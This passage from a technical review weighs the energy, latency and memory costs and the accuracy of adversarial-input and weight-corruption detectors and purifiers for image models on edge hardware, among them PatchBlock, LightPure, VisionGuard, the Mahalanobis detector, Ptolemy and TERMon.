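| Read from main memory (DRAM) | 184 pJ |
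| Read from on-chip cache | 10 pJ |
| Read from a small store beside the arithmetic unit | 1.7 pJ |
| Multiply and add | 0.92 pJ |

One read from DRAM takes as much energy as 200 multiply-and-add operations. RobustEdge's weights take up only about 12 KB, so the accelerator can load them into its cache once and reuse them for many inputs. Reading them from DRAM for every input would take about 1.1 microjoules per check, compared with 0.06 from the cache. A detector with 1 MB of weights would need about 92 microjoules per check for its DRAM reads alone.

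Bartoli and colleagues also measured energy use on a real chip and found that loading the image from flash and preparing it took 268 microjoules, about twice the 136 microjoules for running the person-detection network. A detector that uses the image while it is still in working memory can avoid much of this energy use. A second run of the main model might then take closer to 0.14 than 0.44 mJ in the processor's core.

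### Fewer bits per number

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers cuts the weights to a quarter of their size, and the buffers too if the activations are also 8-bit. Each read from memory then delivers four times as many numbers. Arithmetic also uses less energy. In Moitra and colleagues' energy model, a multiply-and-add takes 0.92 picojoules at 16 bits and 0.23 at 8 bits. The survey *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) cites work that combined quantization with pruning, which removes unneeded weights, to shrink networks 9 to 13 times with little loss of accuracy.

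Good accuracy on ordinary images doesn't guarantee that a detector still catches attacks. Moitra and colleagues' detector uses the average size of each layer's outputs, which it is trained to keep small for clean images and large for attacks. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, its AUROC against PGD attacks was 0.977 with 16-bit numbers and 0.973 with 12-bit numbers. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the same reduction in precision lowered the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.67 and raised the share of attacks that both escaped the detector and fooled the main model from 10% to 15%. At 8 bits and below, the detector performed poorly. It also used more energy than at 12 or 16 bits, because it reached a decision before the last layer less often.

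An earlier detector from the same group tolerated low-precision numbers much better. In *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021) trained a small classifier on activations from one layer of the main model, and report that it stayed accurate even with 1-bit numbers. This may be because coarse rounding can blur the small differences in average output size that the later detector measures, while a classifier that reads many activations may still find a pattern in their signs.

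Sateesan and Dushku encoded TERMon's ranges as compact bit patterns, and the encoded check made the same decision as the unquantized one on every input they tested, because they placed the encoding's steps exactly at the edges of the ranges. They also tried a main model with 8-bit floating-point weights, and the false-positive rate hardly changed, at 0.93% compared with 1.03%. They measured that rate only on harmless images, so it doesn't show whether the monitor catches as many attacks on the smaller model.

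These results don't support a general rule such as "8 bits are enough". Quantizing the main model changes its activations slightly, which can move a detector's scores relative to its threshold. Developers therefore need to set the threshold again on the quantized model and then measure the detection rate at the new threshold.

### How far to trust a cost figure

Operation counts are the weakest evidence of a detector's cost. They are easy to calculate without hardware, but they leave out data movement and how well a network suits the chip. Zhang and colleagues timed two layers of a person-detection network on three microcontrollers. One layer needed twice as many multiply-and-add operations as the other but ran in only 53% to 69% of the other's time. The layer with fewer operations had too few input channels to use the processor's fast instructions that handle several numbers at once.

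A hardware simulation is more informative because it includes memory traffic, but its result depends on the chip being simulated. Moitra and colleagues' detector used very little energy on their simulated accelerator. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small general-purpose computer, the same detector used a much larger share of the total energy, which they attribute to more frequent DRAM reads.

Synthesis estimates come from the software that lays out a circuit for a real chip. They reflect the actual logic and wiring, but the software often has to assume a switching rate for each part. They also cover only the circuit itself. Sateesan and Dushku estimate that TERMon draws 151 mW, which is small compared with a GPU module's power draw but large compared with a microcontroller's. Their estimate leaves out the energy for computing the monitor's eight inputs.

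A current sensor on the board measures the current that the hardware actually draws. *Ultra-Compact CNN Architectures for Tropical Bird Audio Detection on Microcontrollers* (2026) reports such readings for each stage of processing. Its smallest model ran in 21 ms, but preparing the audio brought the total to 53 ms, so measuring the network alone would have missed more than half of the processing time. The measurements come from a faster board than the recorder intended for field use, which is assumed to be about ten times slower and to draw about a tenth of the current. Many built-in sensors also take readings too slowly to capture a check that lasts a millisecond, and they may cover only some of the board's power lines.

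External meters give the best evidence if they sample fast enough and measure the right thing. Lee and colleagues took a million readings a second at the battery of their STM32N6 board, which captures short bursts as well as losses in memory and voltage regulators. Bartoli and colleagues' probes on the processor's core can separate loading from inference but miss the rest of the board. Fanariotis and colleagues subtracted idle power, which isolates the power a run adds but leaves out the standby power that a separate detector chip would add.

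Using a clamp meter around the power cable, Moitra and colleagues found that their detector raised the Raspberry Pi's current by 120 milliamps for up to 1.3 ms. They multiplied this by 12 volts to get 1.9 mJ per check. That figure appears too high, because a Raspberry Pi 4 normally runs on 5 volts, which would give 0.78 mJ.

Benchmarks can also test a device under conditions that differ from its normal use. MLCommons acknowledges that MLPerf Tiny's earlier energy tests didn't reflect devices that sleep between inputs, and its newer streaming test measures power while the device alternates between listening and processing. To measure a detector under realistic conditions, a developer can compare the whole device's battery draw with the detector on and off, at the real input rate and for long enough to include standby and any throttling.

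## Checking the input before the model sees it

An input check sits between the camera and the main model and uses only the image, so its designer doesn't need the main model's weights or activations and doesn't have to retrain that model. This is useful when a company buys the model from a supplier that keeps the internals secret. The check can also stay in place when the supplier sends a new version.

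The drawback is that the check can't reuse anything the main model computes. It has to start from the pixels, so all the time and energy it uses is added to the main model's.

Many input defences clean the image instead of just flagging it. A detector that only scores the image can run at the same time as the main model, but a cleaner has to finish before the main model can start, so its full running time adds to the latency.

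### How PatchBlock works

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner for adversarial patches that runs on a board's CPU while the main model runs on the GPU. The cleaner first cuts the image into square chunks with a sliding window. The researchers chose chunks 50 pixels wide because larger ones can miss a patch and smaller ones take longer to process. If the window moves 10 pixels at a time, for example, a 224 by 224 image gives 18 × 18 = 324 chunks.

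PatchBlock then calculates the mutual information between each chunk and its neighbours, which measures how closely their pixel values are related:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x,y) is the frequency with which values x and y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate frequencies. The result is zero if the two are unrelated. In an example image, the chunks that overlapped a patch had unusually high values. An earlier version compared each chunk with the whole image. Comparing it only with its neighbours cut this step from about 250 ms to 60 ms per image on a laptop, which is still most of PatchBlock's total of about 72 ms.

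The third step uses an isolation forest to find outliers. This is a set of decision trees that keep splitting the chunks into smaller groups, and an unusual chunk ends up alone after fewer splits than an ordinary one. PatchBlock chooses the split that best separates two groups, with averages far apart and little spread within each group, whereas a standard isolation forest splits at random. It also skips values that are unlikely to give a good split. Each tree uses 30% of the chunks, or 97 of the 324 in the example, and has at most seven levels.

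Finally, PatchBlock weakens the most unusual chunks with singular value decomposition (SVD), which expresses a block of pixels as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. PatchBlock keeps the strongest patterns, which hold 85% to 90% of the information, drops the rest and pastes the result back into the image. The patch probably stays visible but loses much of the fine structure that fools the main model.

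The algorithm treats a fixed share of the chunks as outliers, even in a harmless image, so it alters every image and doesn't report whether it found a patch. A designer who also wants an alarm would have to add a threshold on the outlier scores.

### Accuracy and energy

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested PatchBlock against a well-known patch that fools image classifiers, using 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. These are the results on a Jetson Orin Nano.

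| Main model | Clean images | With patch | With patch and PatchBlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 78.15% | 0.7% | 65.45% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.55% | 3.05% | 66.0% |
| ViT-16 | 83.95% | 0.05% | 78.1% |

PatchBlock recovers most of the lost accuracy. The results for a second patch, LAVAN, are similar, except that ViT-16 reached 83.2% with PatchBlock on the Orin Nano but only about 73% on the other two computers. The researchers attribute differences between computers to the random choice of images, but they say this accounts for about one percentage point, which is too little to explain a ten-point gap.

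The person-detection test of PatchBlock used the patch that Thys and colleagues designed to hide people from YOLO models. On INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, the patch reduced YOLOv4's accuracy from 100% to 14.28%. With PatchBlock, the model's average precision was 92.86%. Average precision is a different measure from accuracy, so the recovery is hard to quantify. The 14.28% and 92.86% figures are also about 2/14 and 13/14, which suggests that the test may have included very few people.

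All of these patches target only the main model. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's architecture "and other details", but they don't test a patch made to get past PatchBlock.

The paper also compares the defence's cost with the costs of ODDR, an earlier defence from the same group, and Jedi, which finds patches by their high entropy.

| Defence | Time per image | Energy per batch |
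|---|---|---|
| PatchBlock | 0.317 s | 15.83 J |
| ODDR | 0.431 s | 20.57 J |
| Jedi | 1.133 s | 48.87 J |

The time and energy columns appear to come from different machines. PatchBlock's 0.317 seconds matches its time on the Orin Nano, but the researchers estimated energy from the power sensors of a laptop with an Intel processor and a large GPU. Dividing 15.83 J by 0.317 s gives 50 watts, twice the Orin Nano's maximum. If a batch contains two to four images, as elsewhere in the paper, PatchBlock used 4 to 8 J per image on the laptop. The three defences may well rank the same on a small board, but the energy figures probably don't apply there.

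If PatchBlock raises the Orin Nano's power draw by 5 watts, one check takes roughly 1.6 J. That is about 150 times the energy the battery-run doorway camera described earlier uses for each picture, so PatchBlock would need far too much energy for that camera.

### Is PatchBlock fast enough for real time?

For live video, the timings Chattopadhyay and colleagues report don't support their claims that PatchBlock is suitable for real-time use and that running it on the CPU preserves throughput. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their figures, using the pipeline formula and ignoring transfer time.

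| Computer | PatchBlock | ResNet-50 | Images per second without and with PatchBlock | Delay per image with PatchBlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 74 ms | 18 ms | 56 and 14 | 92 ms |
| Jetson Orin | 204 ms | 61 ms | 16 and 5 | 265 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 318 ms | 72 ms | 14 and 3 | 390 ms |

PatchBlock is the slowest stage of the pipeline, and on the Orin Nano it cuts throughput by more than three quarters. The loss would be greater with a faster main model, such as the ResNet50 that Chakraborty and colleagues ran on the same type of board. PatchBlock may also slow the main model by keeping the CPU busy, because the CPU has to launch the GPU's operations.

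Person detection takes longer because the images are larger. PatchBlock takes 1.38 seconds to process a 416 by 416 image from INRIA on the Orin Nano. A car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres in that time. A full camera frame would probably take longer.

PatchBlock takes longer to run than the main model, so the researchers clean two to four images at a time before passing them to the GPU. They chose that number because they say PatchBlock takes two to four times as long, although the ratio in their own measurements ranges from 2.1 to 5.5.

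Batching can raise throughput if the CPU has idle cores. In the best case, the Orin Nano would clean four images in the time it now takes to clean one, and throughput would rise to about 12.6 images a second, close to the 14 that ResNet-50 reaches alone. But PatchBlock already spreads its mutual-information calculations over several cores, so the four images would have to share them. If a batch of four takes four times as long as one image, it needs 1.27 seconds and throughput stays at about 3 images a second.

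Batching can't shorten the delay. With a camera at 30 frames a second, the first frame in a batch of four waits 100 ms for the last. Its result arrives after about 490 ms in the best case and 1.44 seconds in the worst, compared with 390 ms without batching. That delay is acceptable for recorded footage but not for braking.

PatchBlock may be fast enough for a slower task, such as unlocking a door, where the device classifies one small image and a half-second delay is acceptable. Speeding up the code, starting with the mutual-information step, could make it practical for more tasks.

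### Cleaning in a single step

PatchBlock is meant for patches. A cleaner for small perturbations has to process the whole image, which is slow with a diffusion model because it takes many steps. *LightPure* (Khalili, Park and colleagues, 2024) reduced the process to one step with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones.

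During training, LightPure adds noise to a clean image x₀ twice:

x₁ = √(1 − β₁) x₀ + √β₁ ε

x₂ = √(1 − β₂) x₁ + √β₂ ε

Here ε is random noise, β₁ is 0.0167 and β₂ is 0.0331. The generator receives only x₂ and has to recover the clean image. LightPure then adds noise to the generator's output, and the discriminator compares the result with x₁. On the device, the incoming image replaces x₁, since an attack is also a kind of noise. The device adds noise once and runs the generator once.

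Without the second dose of noise, the generator tended to copy its input, including the attack, and robustness fell by more than 50%. Training also rewards the generator for preserving brightness, contrast and structure, so that the cleaned image still shows the same object.

A chart in the paper shows that a Jetson Orin Nano took 0.11 seconds to clean and classify one CIFAR-10 image and 0.09 seconds for one German traffic sign image, but the text elsewhere gives 0.2 seconds. Khalili and colleagues timed one image at a time because they assume that a system such as a self-driving car can't wait for a batch. That assumption is also a reason to doubt PatchBlock's remedy.

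These images measure 32 by 32 pixels. A 640 by 480 frame has 300 times as many, so LightPure's speed on them is weak evidence of how fast it would run on live video. The generator takes up 174 MB, while the CIFAR-10 classifier it protects takes up 3.3 MB. The generator would fill about 2% of the Orin Nano's memory, but it is over 40 times the size of an STM32N6's working memory. Developers have to retrain LightPure and find a suitable noise level for each dataset, which weakens the case that such a defence is easy to add.

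### Faster diffusion models

*Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026), from the European project GuardAI, also gives running times in seconds for the project's purifier, which Savva and colleagues describe and the report calls VisionGuard. VisionGuard uses as few as 30 denoising steps instead of about 1,000. Distilled VisionGuard is the smaller model that imitates it. The team timed both on a Jetson Xavier NX, using CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ, a set of larger face photographs.

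| Purifier | Time, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under PGD, CIFAR-10 | Time, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.84% | 0% | |
| Standard diffusion | 4.70 s | 87.16% | 83.14% | 214 s |
| VisionGuard | 0.22 s | 89.83% | 82.38% | 7.57 s |
| Distilled VisionGuard | 0.14 s | 80.63% | 63.64% | 3.15 s |

The speed-up is large, but standard diffusion is so slow that even the fastest version takes over three seconds for a photograph of a face. On CIFAR-10, distillation saves only 0.08 seconds per image and lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points on clean images and 19 points under attack. Plain VisionGuard looks like the better choice there unless memory is very tight.

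VisionGuard kept 78.4% accuracy against an adaptive attack on CelebA-HQ, nearly 23 percentage points more than standard diffusion, but this result should be treated with some caution. Pikoulis and colleagues attribute the difference to VisionGuard's lack of randomness, which they say masks the gradients that the attack tries to follow. Masked gradients are usually a warning sign because harmful inputs may still exist, and an attacker with a better search method could find them.

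Another GuardAI purifier is also called LightPure but is unrelated to the 2024 system. It splits the image into coarse and fine detail, shrinks the weakest fine detail towards zero and uses a small neural network, not a generative model, to restore edges and texture. It repeats these steps a fixed number of times. It adds less than 0.5% to the parameters of the driving model it protects and processes 17 images a second, or about 59 ms each. In tests with PGD, it improved the driving model's outlines of the drivable road by up to 167% compared with no defence. Of the cleaners discussed here, it comes closest to running fast enough for live video, but the team has not yet tested it against a wider range of attacks.

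Other researchers have sped up purification, mainly on larger GPUs. *DBLP* and *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) both train a model to go almost directly from a noisy image to a clean one. The second method uses the classifier and the correct labels during training, so its developers need access to the main model. *FMVP* (2026) reports 1.44 seconds per video on a desktop GPU, compared with 35.9 seconds for an early diffusion purifier, and the same model can also detect attacks.

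Cleaners for backdoors, hidden triggers an attacker plants during training, face similar limits. *ODPure* (2026) takes about 15 seconds per image on a desktop GPU. *SemPurify* (2026) takes only 0.51 seconds on a data-centre GPU, but its memory use peaks at 5.8 GB, about 70% of what an Orin Nano has.

### The effect on harmless images

Cleaning the input can replace detection when a device has no good way to respond to an alarm. For example, a drone over a crowd can't stop working, but a cleaned image lets it carry on. However, cleaning raises no alarm, even when it fails.

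Cleaning every image also alters the harmless ones, which are usually the vast majority. The resulting loss of accuracy varies widely. LightPure (2024) lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by about 4% and hardly affected accuracy on traffic signs. VisionGuard lowered clean accuracy from 87.14% to 70.86% on aerial photographs, which are GuardAI's main target. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe PatchBlock's effect on clean images as minimal, but their tables give clean accuracy only without it.

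A simple calculation shows when cleaning pays off. Let a be the accuracy lost on clean images, b the accuracy gained on attacked ones and p the share of images that are attacked. Cleaning every image raises overall accuracy only if

p > a / (a + b)

On aerial photographs under PGD, VisionGuard lowers accuracy on clean images by 16.3 percentage points and raises it on attacked images by 63.0, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than 20% of the images are attacked. On CIFAR-10, the threshold is about 5%. A designer may accept lower overall accuracy if an error caused by an attacker does more harm than an ordinary one, but a drone that misreads an extra one in six clean images may not be much use.

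Some cleaners do less damage by changing only part of the image. SaliSAM, another GuardAI method, uses the main model's activations and a large segmentation model to find a patch, then fills in the area. On INRIA, it restored the correct result for 86% of images attacked with a single patch and spoiled it for about 1% of clean ones. On a more varied set of photographs, it restored 56% and spoiled 2.4%. SaliSAM needs no training, but it isn't a pure input check because it depends on the main model's activations.

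A cleaner also can't reliably restore an object that a patch covers. Pikoulis and colleagues placed plain grey squares on objects in aerial images, and the main model's average precision fell from 0.993 to 0.165. The squares contained no adversarial pattern to remove, and they probably hid much of the objects, which look small from the air.

### Cleaning only the suspicious inputs

A detector can limit both the damage and the cost by deciding which inputs to clean. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies this idea to recordings. A light purification step helps to score every recording, and a stronger one runs only if the score looks suspicious. The average time is

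average time = light step and scoring + share flagged × strong step

For one of the three main models tested, the light step and scoring took 6.08 seconds and the strong step 42.34 seconds on a workstation GPU. The detector flagged 5.1% of harmless recordings and 93% of attacked ones for the strong step, so harmless recordings took 8.2 seconds on average and attacked ones 45.5 seconds. With another main model, the false-positive rate was 23.9%, and harmless recordings took 14.9 seconds on average even though the strong step was much faster.

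If a detector with the first model's rates selected the aerial photographs for VisionGuard to clean, and its errors were unrelated to VisionGuard's, accuracy on unattacked images would fall by about 0.8 percentage points instead of 16. Accuracy under PGD would be about 59% instead of 63%. Cleaning would then raise overall accuracy if more than about 1.4% of images were attacked.

The saving applies only to the average. A flagged input still goes through both steps, so in the audio example the latency budget has to cover the full 48 seconds. An attacker who can't fool the main model may still be able to drain the battery or delay the output by triggering the slow step on every input.

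## Reading the model's own internal values

A detector that reads the main model's activations, unlike an input check, can reuse work the device has already done. A 34-layer ResNet, a common image classifier, needs roughly a billion multiply-and-add operations for a 32 by 32 image. Its last layers produce 512 channels of 4 by 4 numbers, and averaging every channel takes only about 8,000 additions. The detector compares these 512 averages with a record of their usual values on clean inputs.

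The designer of such a detector needs access to the model's activations. Paul and Zuzak point out that these detectors don't suit a black-box model, such as one that a company has licensed and can run but not inspect. Compilers can also make activations harder to read, because they often merge neighbouring layers so that the accelerator never writes the values between them to memory. Writing those values out for a detector takes time and energy.

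The record of clean behaviour takes up memory and applies to only one version of the main model. If the supplier retrains that model, the developer has to run clean data through the new version to rebuild the record.

### The Mahalanobis detector

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) describes a detector that measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the nearest class. Researchers still use it as a baseline.

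Let f(x) be the list of d channel averages for an input x. From the training data, the developer computes the mean μ_c of these lists for each class c. The developer also computes one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much each average varies and which averages vary together. The score is

M(x) = max_c [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

Without the minus sign, the expression in brackets is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It gives more weight to a deviation in a number that varies little. Suppose two averages vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A deviation of 2 in the first adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16. The score is near zero for an input close to a class mean and strongly negative for one far from every class, so the device flags inputs whose score falls below a threshold.

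With C classes, the detector stores the class means and the inverse of Σ, a total of (C + d) × d numbers. For 10 classes and 512 averages, that is 267,264 numbers, or 1.07 MB at 32 bits each, about a quarter of the STM32N6's working memory. The inverse is symmetric, so the software can store only half of it, which reduces the total to about 0.55 MB.

Applying the formula separately to each class takes about 2.6 million multiply-and-add operations. Multiplying out the squared distance makes this much cheaper:

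fᵀΣ⁻¹f − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The device computes Σ⁻¹f once and reuses it for every class, and the developer can calculate the last term in advance. The check then takes about d² + (C + 1)d = 268,000 operations, less than 0.03% of the one billion the main model needs.

Reading the stored values from DRAM uses most of the energy, about 49 microjoules compared with about 0.25 for the arithmetic, based on the energy figures that Moitra and colleagues assume for 16-bit numbers.

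### The cheap version and the tested version

Lee and colleagues add two steps to improve the score. One is to compute a score at several layers and combine the scores in a weighted sum, with weights learned from examples of attacks. This still takes little memory and computation, because earlier layers usually have fewer channels. In a typical ResNet with layers of 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, the first three matrices together are about a third the size of the last.

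The other step shifts the input slightly in the direction that raises its score, x̂ = x + ε·sign(∇M(x)), and runs the main model again. This tends to separate clean inputs from abnormal ones more clearly. But finding that direction requires a backward pass through the main model, which usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. The published algorithm repeats the whole step for every layer it scores, and many edge accelerators can only run forward passes. This step removes most of the advantage of reusing existing activations.

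The researchers measured each step's effect on out-of-distribution inputs. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and showed it photographs of house numbers. The false-positive rate was 5%.

| Version | House numbers detected |
|---|---|
| Last layer only | 54.5% |
| Last layer, shifted input | 92.3% |
| Several layers | 91.5% |
| Several layers, shifted input | 96.4% |

Combining layers therefore gives most of the improvement without a backward pass. However, the published results for adversarial inputs use both steps, so they don't show how many attacks a detector would catch by combining layers alone.

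The detector did well on the same ResNet, with an AUROC of 0.999 for FGSM and 0.958 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. When it learned its layer weights from FGSM examples alone, the AUROC for Carlini-Wagner fell only to 0.939. For DeepFool, which looks for a small change that moves the input into another class, the AUROC fell from 0.916 to 0.781.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for the Mahalanobis detector, tested on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The detector correctly sorted inputs into clean and attacked 91.3% of the time for PGD and 86.4% for adversarial patches, but only 73.8% for FGSM and 73.6% for Carlini-Wagner. Kaul and colleagues were comparing it with their own detector and may have tuned it less carefully than its designers did.

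They also tested the detector on a vision transformer, a different type of network, against six attacks. Its F1-score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was between 0.65 and 0.67 on each. If half of the test inputs were attacks, flagging every input would also score 0.67. A detector that works well on one main model may therefore be useless on another.

### Ptolemy's activation paths

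The detector in *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) records which neurons contribute most to each class, on the theory that an attack produces a wrong answer through neurons that don't normally contribute much to the predicted class.

A neuron's output is a sum of products, each an input multiplied by a weight. Ptolemy starts with the output for the predicted class, ranks its products and selects the fewest whose sum reaches a chosen share of that output. In the paper's example, the output is 0.46 and the share is 60%, so the products have to reach 0.276. The two largest add up to 0.3, so their inputs are the important neurons. Ptolemy then repeats the process for each important neuron, layer by layer, back to the start of the network. The important neurons form the activation path for the network's input, which is stored as one bit per neuron.

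Ptolemy builds the record for a class by combining the paths of correctly classified training images, so the record includes every neuron that was important for at least one of them. The record grows little after about 100 images. On the device, Ptolemy measures how much the path of a new input overlaps with the record for the predicted class. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees, then uses this overlap to classify the input as adversarial or benign in about 2,000 operations.

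Finding paths takes much more time and memory than comparing them. The basic method stores every product, which takes 9 to 420 times as much memory, and then sorts many of them. On AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, this adds at most about 30% to the number of operations. But the overhead of a software version was 15.4 times the main model's running time, partly because a chip can't sort numbers in parallel as easily as it can multiply them. On ResNet50, the overhead was 50.7 times.

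Gan and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm, the compiler and the accelerator. In the versions that need less computation, a comparator in each arithmetic unit checks every product against a fixed threshold and stores a single bit, which avoids sorting. The fastest version also picks out important neurons from the first layer forwards instead of from the last layer backwards. The compiler can then reorder the instructions so that the accelerator runs one layer while a separate circuit extracts the path from the previous layer. This hides much of the detector's running time but doesn't reduce its energy use.

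The table shows the combined cost of the main model and the detector, relative to the main model alone.

| Version | Time, AlexNet | Energy, AlexNet | Time, ResNet18 | Energy, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards, with sorting | 12.3× | 7.7× | 195.4× | 105.9× |
| Backwards, fixed threshold | 1.2× | 1.1× | 3.2× | 2.0× |
| Forwards, fixed threshold | 1.02× | 1.16× | 2.1× | about 2× |

The paper's headline 2% overhead applies only to AlexNet. With the 40 ms main model in the earlier car example, a 2% overhead would add less than a millisecond, but the ResNet18 figure would add 44 ms, more than twice the detector's budget. The most accurate version, which uses sorting, ran much faster when the researchers limited it to AlexNet's last three layers. It then took 1.1 times as long as the main model alone, with almost the same accuracy.

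These figures come from a circuit design and a simulator, not a finished chip. The design adds a modest 5.2% to the accelerator's area, but a team that buys a Jetson module can't add comparators to the module's arithmetic units. The fixed-threshold versions also need 1.6 MB of extra memory for AlexNet and 2.2 MB for ResNet18. The ResNet18 figure is about half the memory of an STM32N6.

### TERMon's eight numbers

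The eight numbers that TERMon checks come from four stages of the main model's run.

| Source | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Input | mean, standard deviation |
| First convolutional layer | mean activation, share of zeros |
| First fully connected layer | largest activation |
| Output | highest probability, gap between the two highest, entropy |

A circuit can gather the first five numbers in a single pass, without storing the values it has already seen. It keeps a running value s and updates it as each new value z arrives. For the mean, it adds z to s. For the share of zeros, it adds 1 to s whenever z is zero. For the maximum, it replaces s with z if z is larger. For the standard deviation, it keeps running totals of both z and z². The last three numbers come from the main model's ten outputs.

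Sateesan and Dushku grouped their 50,000 clean runs of the main model by predicted class and, for each class, set a lower and an upper limit for each of the eight numbers. Dividing the 1% false-positive allowance among the 16 limits leaves 0.0625% for each. A class has about 5,000 images on average, so only about three lie beyond each limit, and a few unusual images can move a limit noticeably.

### One number worked by hand

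Suppose there are only three classes, and the largest activation is always a whole number. On clean images, it ranges from 4 to 9 for cats, 6 to 12 for dogs and 2 to 7 for ships.

TERMon turns these limits into thresholds. It keeps each upper limit and subtracts one step from each lower limit, because "more than 3" is the same as "at least 4" for whole numbers. The sorted thresholds are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 12. For each threshold, the circuit writes a 1 if the value is higher and a 0 if it isn't. The result is called a thermometer code because the ones fill in from one end as the value rises.

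| | >1 | >3 | >5 | >7 | >9 | >12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for a value of 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat pattern (4 to 9) | 1 | 1 | any | any | 0 | 0 |
| Dog pattern (6 to 12) | 1 | 1 | 1 | any | any | 0 |
| Ship pattern (2 to 7) | 1 | any | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each position in these ternary patterns can be 1, 0 or "any". A value of 8 fits the cat and dog patterns but not the ship pattern, which requires a 0 under ">7". TERMon therefore accepts the value if the main model predicts a cat and flags it if the model predicts a ship.

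In hardware, each pattern consists of two rows of bits. V holds the required values, and M has a 1 wherever the position matters. The input matches if

(code XOR V) AND M = 0

For the ship pattern, V is 100000 and M is 100111. XORing the code 111100 with V gives 011100, which marks the positions where the two differ. ANDing that result with M keeps only the positions that matter and gives 000100. One bit is still set, so the code does not match the pattern.

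With ten classes, each of the eight numbers has 20 thresholds, so the code is 160 bits long. The circuit compares it with all ten class patterns at once, then uses the result for the predicted class. It flags the input if any of the eight numbers is out of range. The thresholds take up 160 × 16 = 2,560 bits and the patterns take up 10 × 2 × 160 = 3,200 bits, for the total of 5,760 bits mentioned earlier.

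### The circuit and the missing step

About 1,400 of the circuit's 3,733 lookup tables only connect it to the processor, and it needs no multipliers.

Of the estimated 151 mW, 47 mW comes from switching. The rest is static power, which the chip draws even when nothing changes. In the prototype, the main model runs on the Arm processor, so the FPGA is there only for the monitor. The FPGA would draw 14 times the average power of the battery-run doorway camera described earlier. A device that already runs its main model on an FPGA would need much less extra power.

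The prototype still gathers the eight numbers in software, so the two cycles cover only the comparison. The first convolutional layer has 32 channels, so if it keeps the image at 32 by 32 pixels, it produces 32,768 values. A circuit that read one value per cycle would take 0.24 ms to read them all at the monitor's top speed, about 16,000 times as long as the comparison. It could do much of this reading while the layer is still computing, but the researchers haven't built it yet.

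In *BARE-AI*, Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) designed hardware for this step. Counters inside the accelerator collect statistics from each layer as the main model runs, and a small neural network checks them. From a circuit design, they estimate that this adds less than 3% to energy use, less than 4% to chip area and about 10% to running time. With only 20 counters, the added running time falls to about 6%. But on the slow accelerator they assume, 10% of AlexNet's running time is 60 ms, three times the detector's budget in the car example.

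BARE-AI's accuracy is less certain than its overhead. Rahaman and colleagues measured detection with a larger set of classifiers running on a GPU, while the overhead estimates are for the small network meant to imitate them. They also designed BARE-AI to detect flipped bits in the main model's weights, not adversarial inputs.

### What TERMon catches

To test TERMon on corrupted weights, Sateesan and Dushku made 18 corrupted versions of a main model with 32-bit floating-point weights by flipping between 1 and 500 random bits. Eight of these worked as well as the original, and TERMon flagged about 1% of their runs, the same as for an uncorrupted model. The other ten lost 50 to 74 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged 66.5% to 100% of their runs. TERMon can also combine its flags over several inputs, which suits lasting corruption.

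A single flipped bit can make a floating-point weight enormous and push an activation far out of range, but integer weights can't grow this way. In the 8-bit and 4-bit integer versions, even 500 random flips hardly affected accuracy, so there were too few harmful cases to test. Many edge devices use 8-bit integers, so TERMon may have little random damage to detect on them. An attacker who chose which bits to flip might do more harm, but the researchers didn't test that.

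TERMon catches only 16.1% of successful PGD attacks, and most of those catches depend on having separate ranges for each class. With one set of ranges for all classes, it catches 4.1%. When an attack makes the main model mistake a cat for a ship, TERMon compares the cat's activations with the ranges for ships, and they sometimes fall outside, like the value of 8 in the example.

### Why it misses most attacks

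TERMon's encoding might lose too much detail, its range check might be too simple, or the eight numbers might barely change under attack. Sateesan and Dushku looked at each explanation separately.

The encoding isn't the cause, since it never changed a decision. A poor encoding can ruin a detector, though. With evenly spaced thresholds, the detection rate for one harmful weight corruption fell from 66.6% to 2.0%.

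To test the decision rule, the researchers replaced the range check with the Mahalanobis distance from the predicted class's mean, computed on the same eight numbers. The new rule flagged 1% of clean inputs.

| Input | TERMon | Mahalanobis distance, same eight numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy weight corruption | 66.5% | 66.4% |
| House numbers | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Successful PGD attacks | 16.1% | 2.5% |
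| Successful FGSM attacks | 1.3% | close to the false-positive rate |

The more sophisticated rule does no better on any of them. It combines all eight deviations into one distance, so seven normal numbers can hide one that is far out of range. It caught 27.6% of images with severely corrupted contrast, while a simple threshold on the input's standard deviation caught 82.4%.

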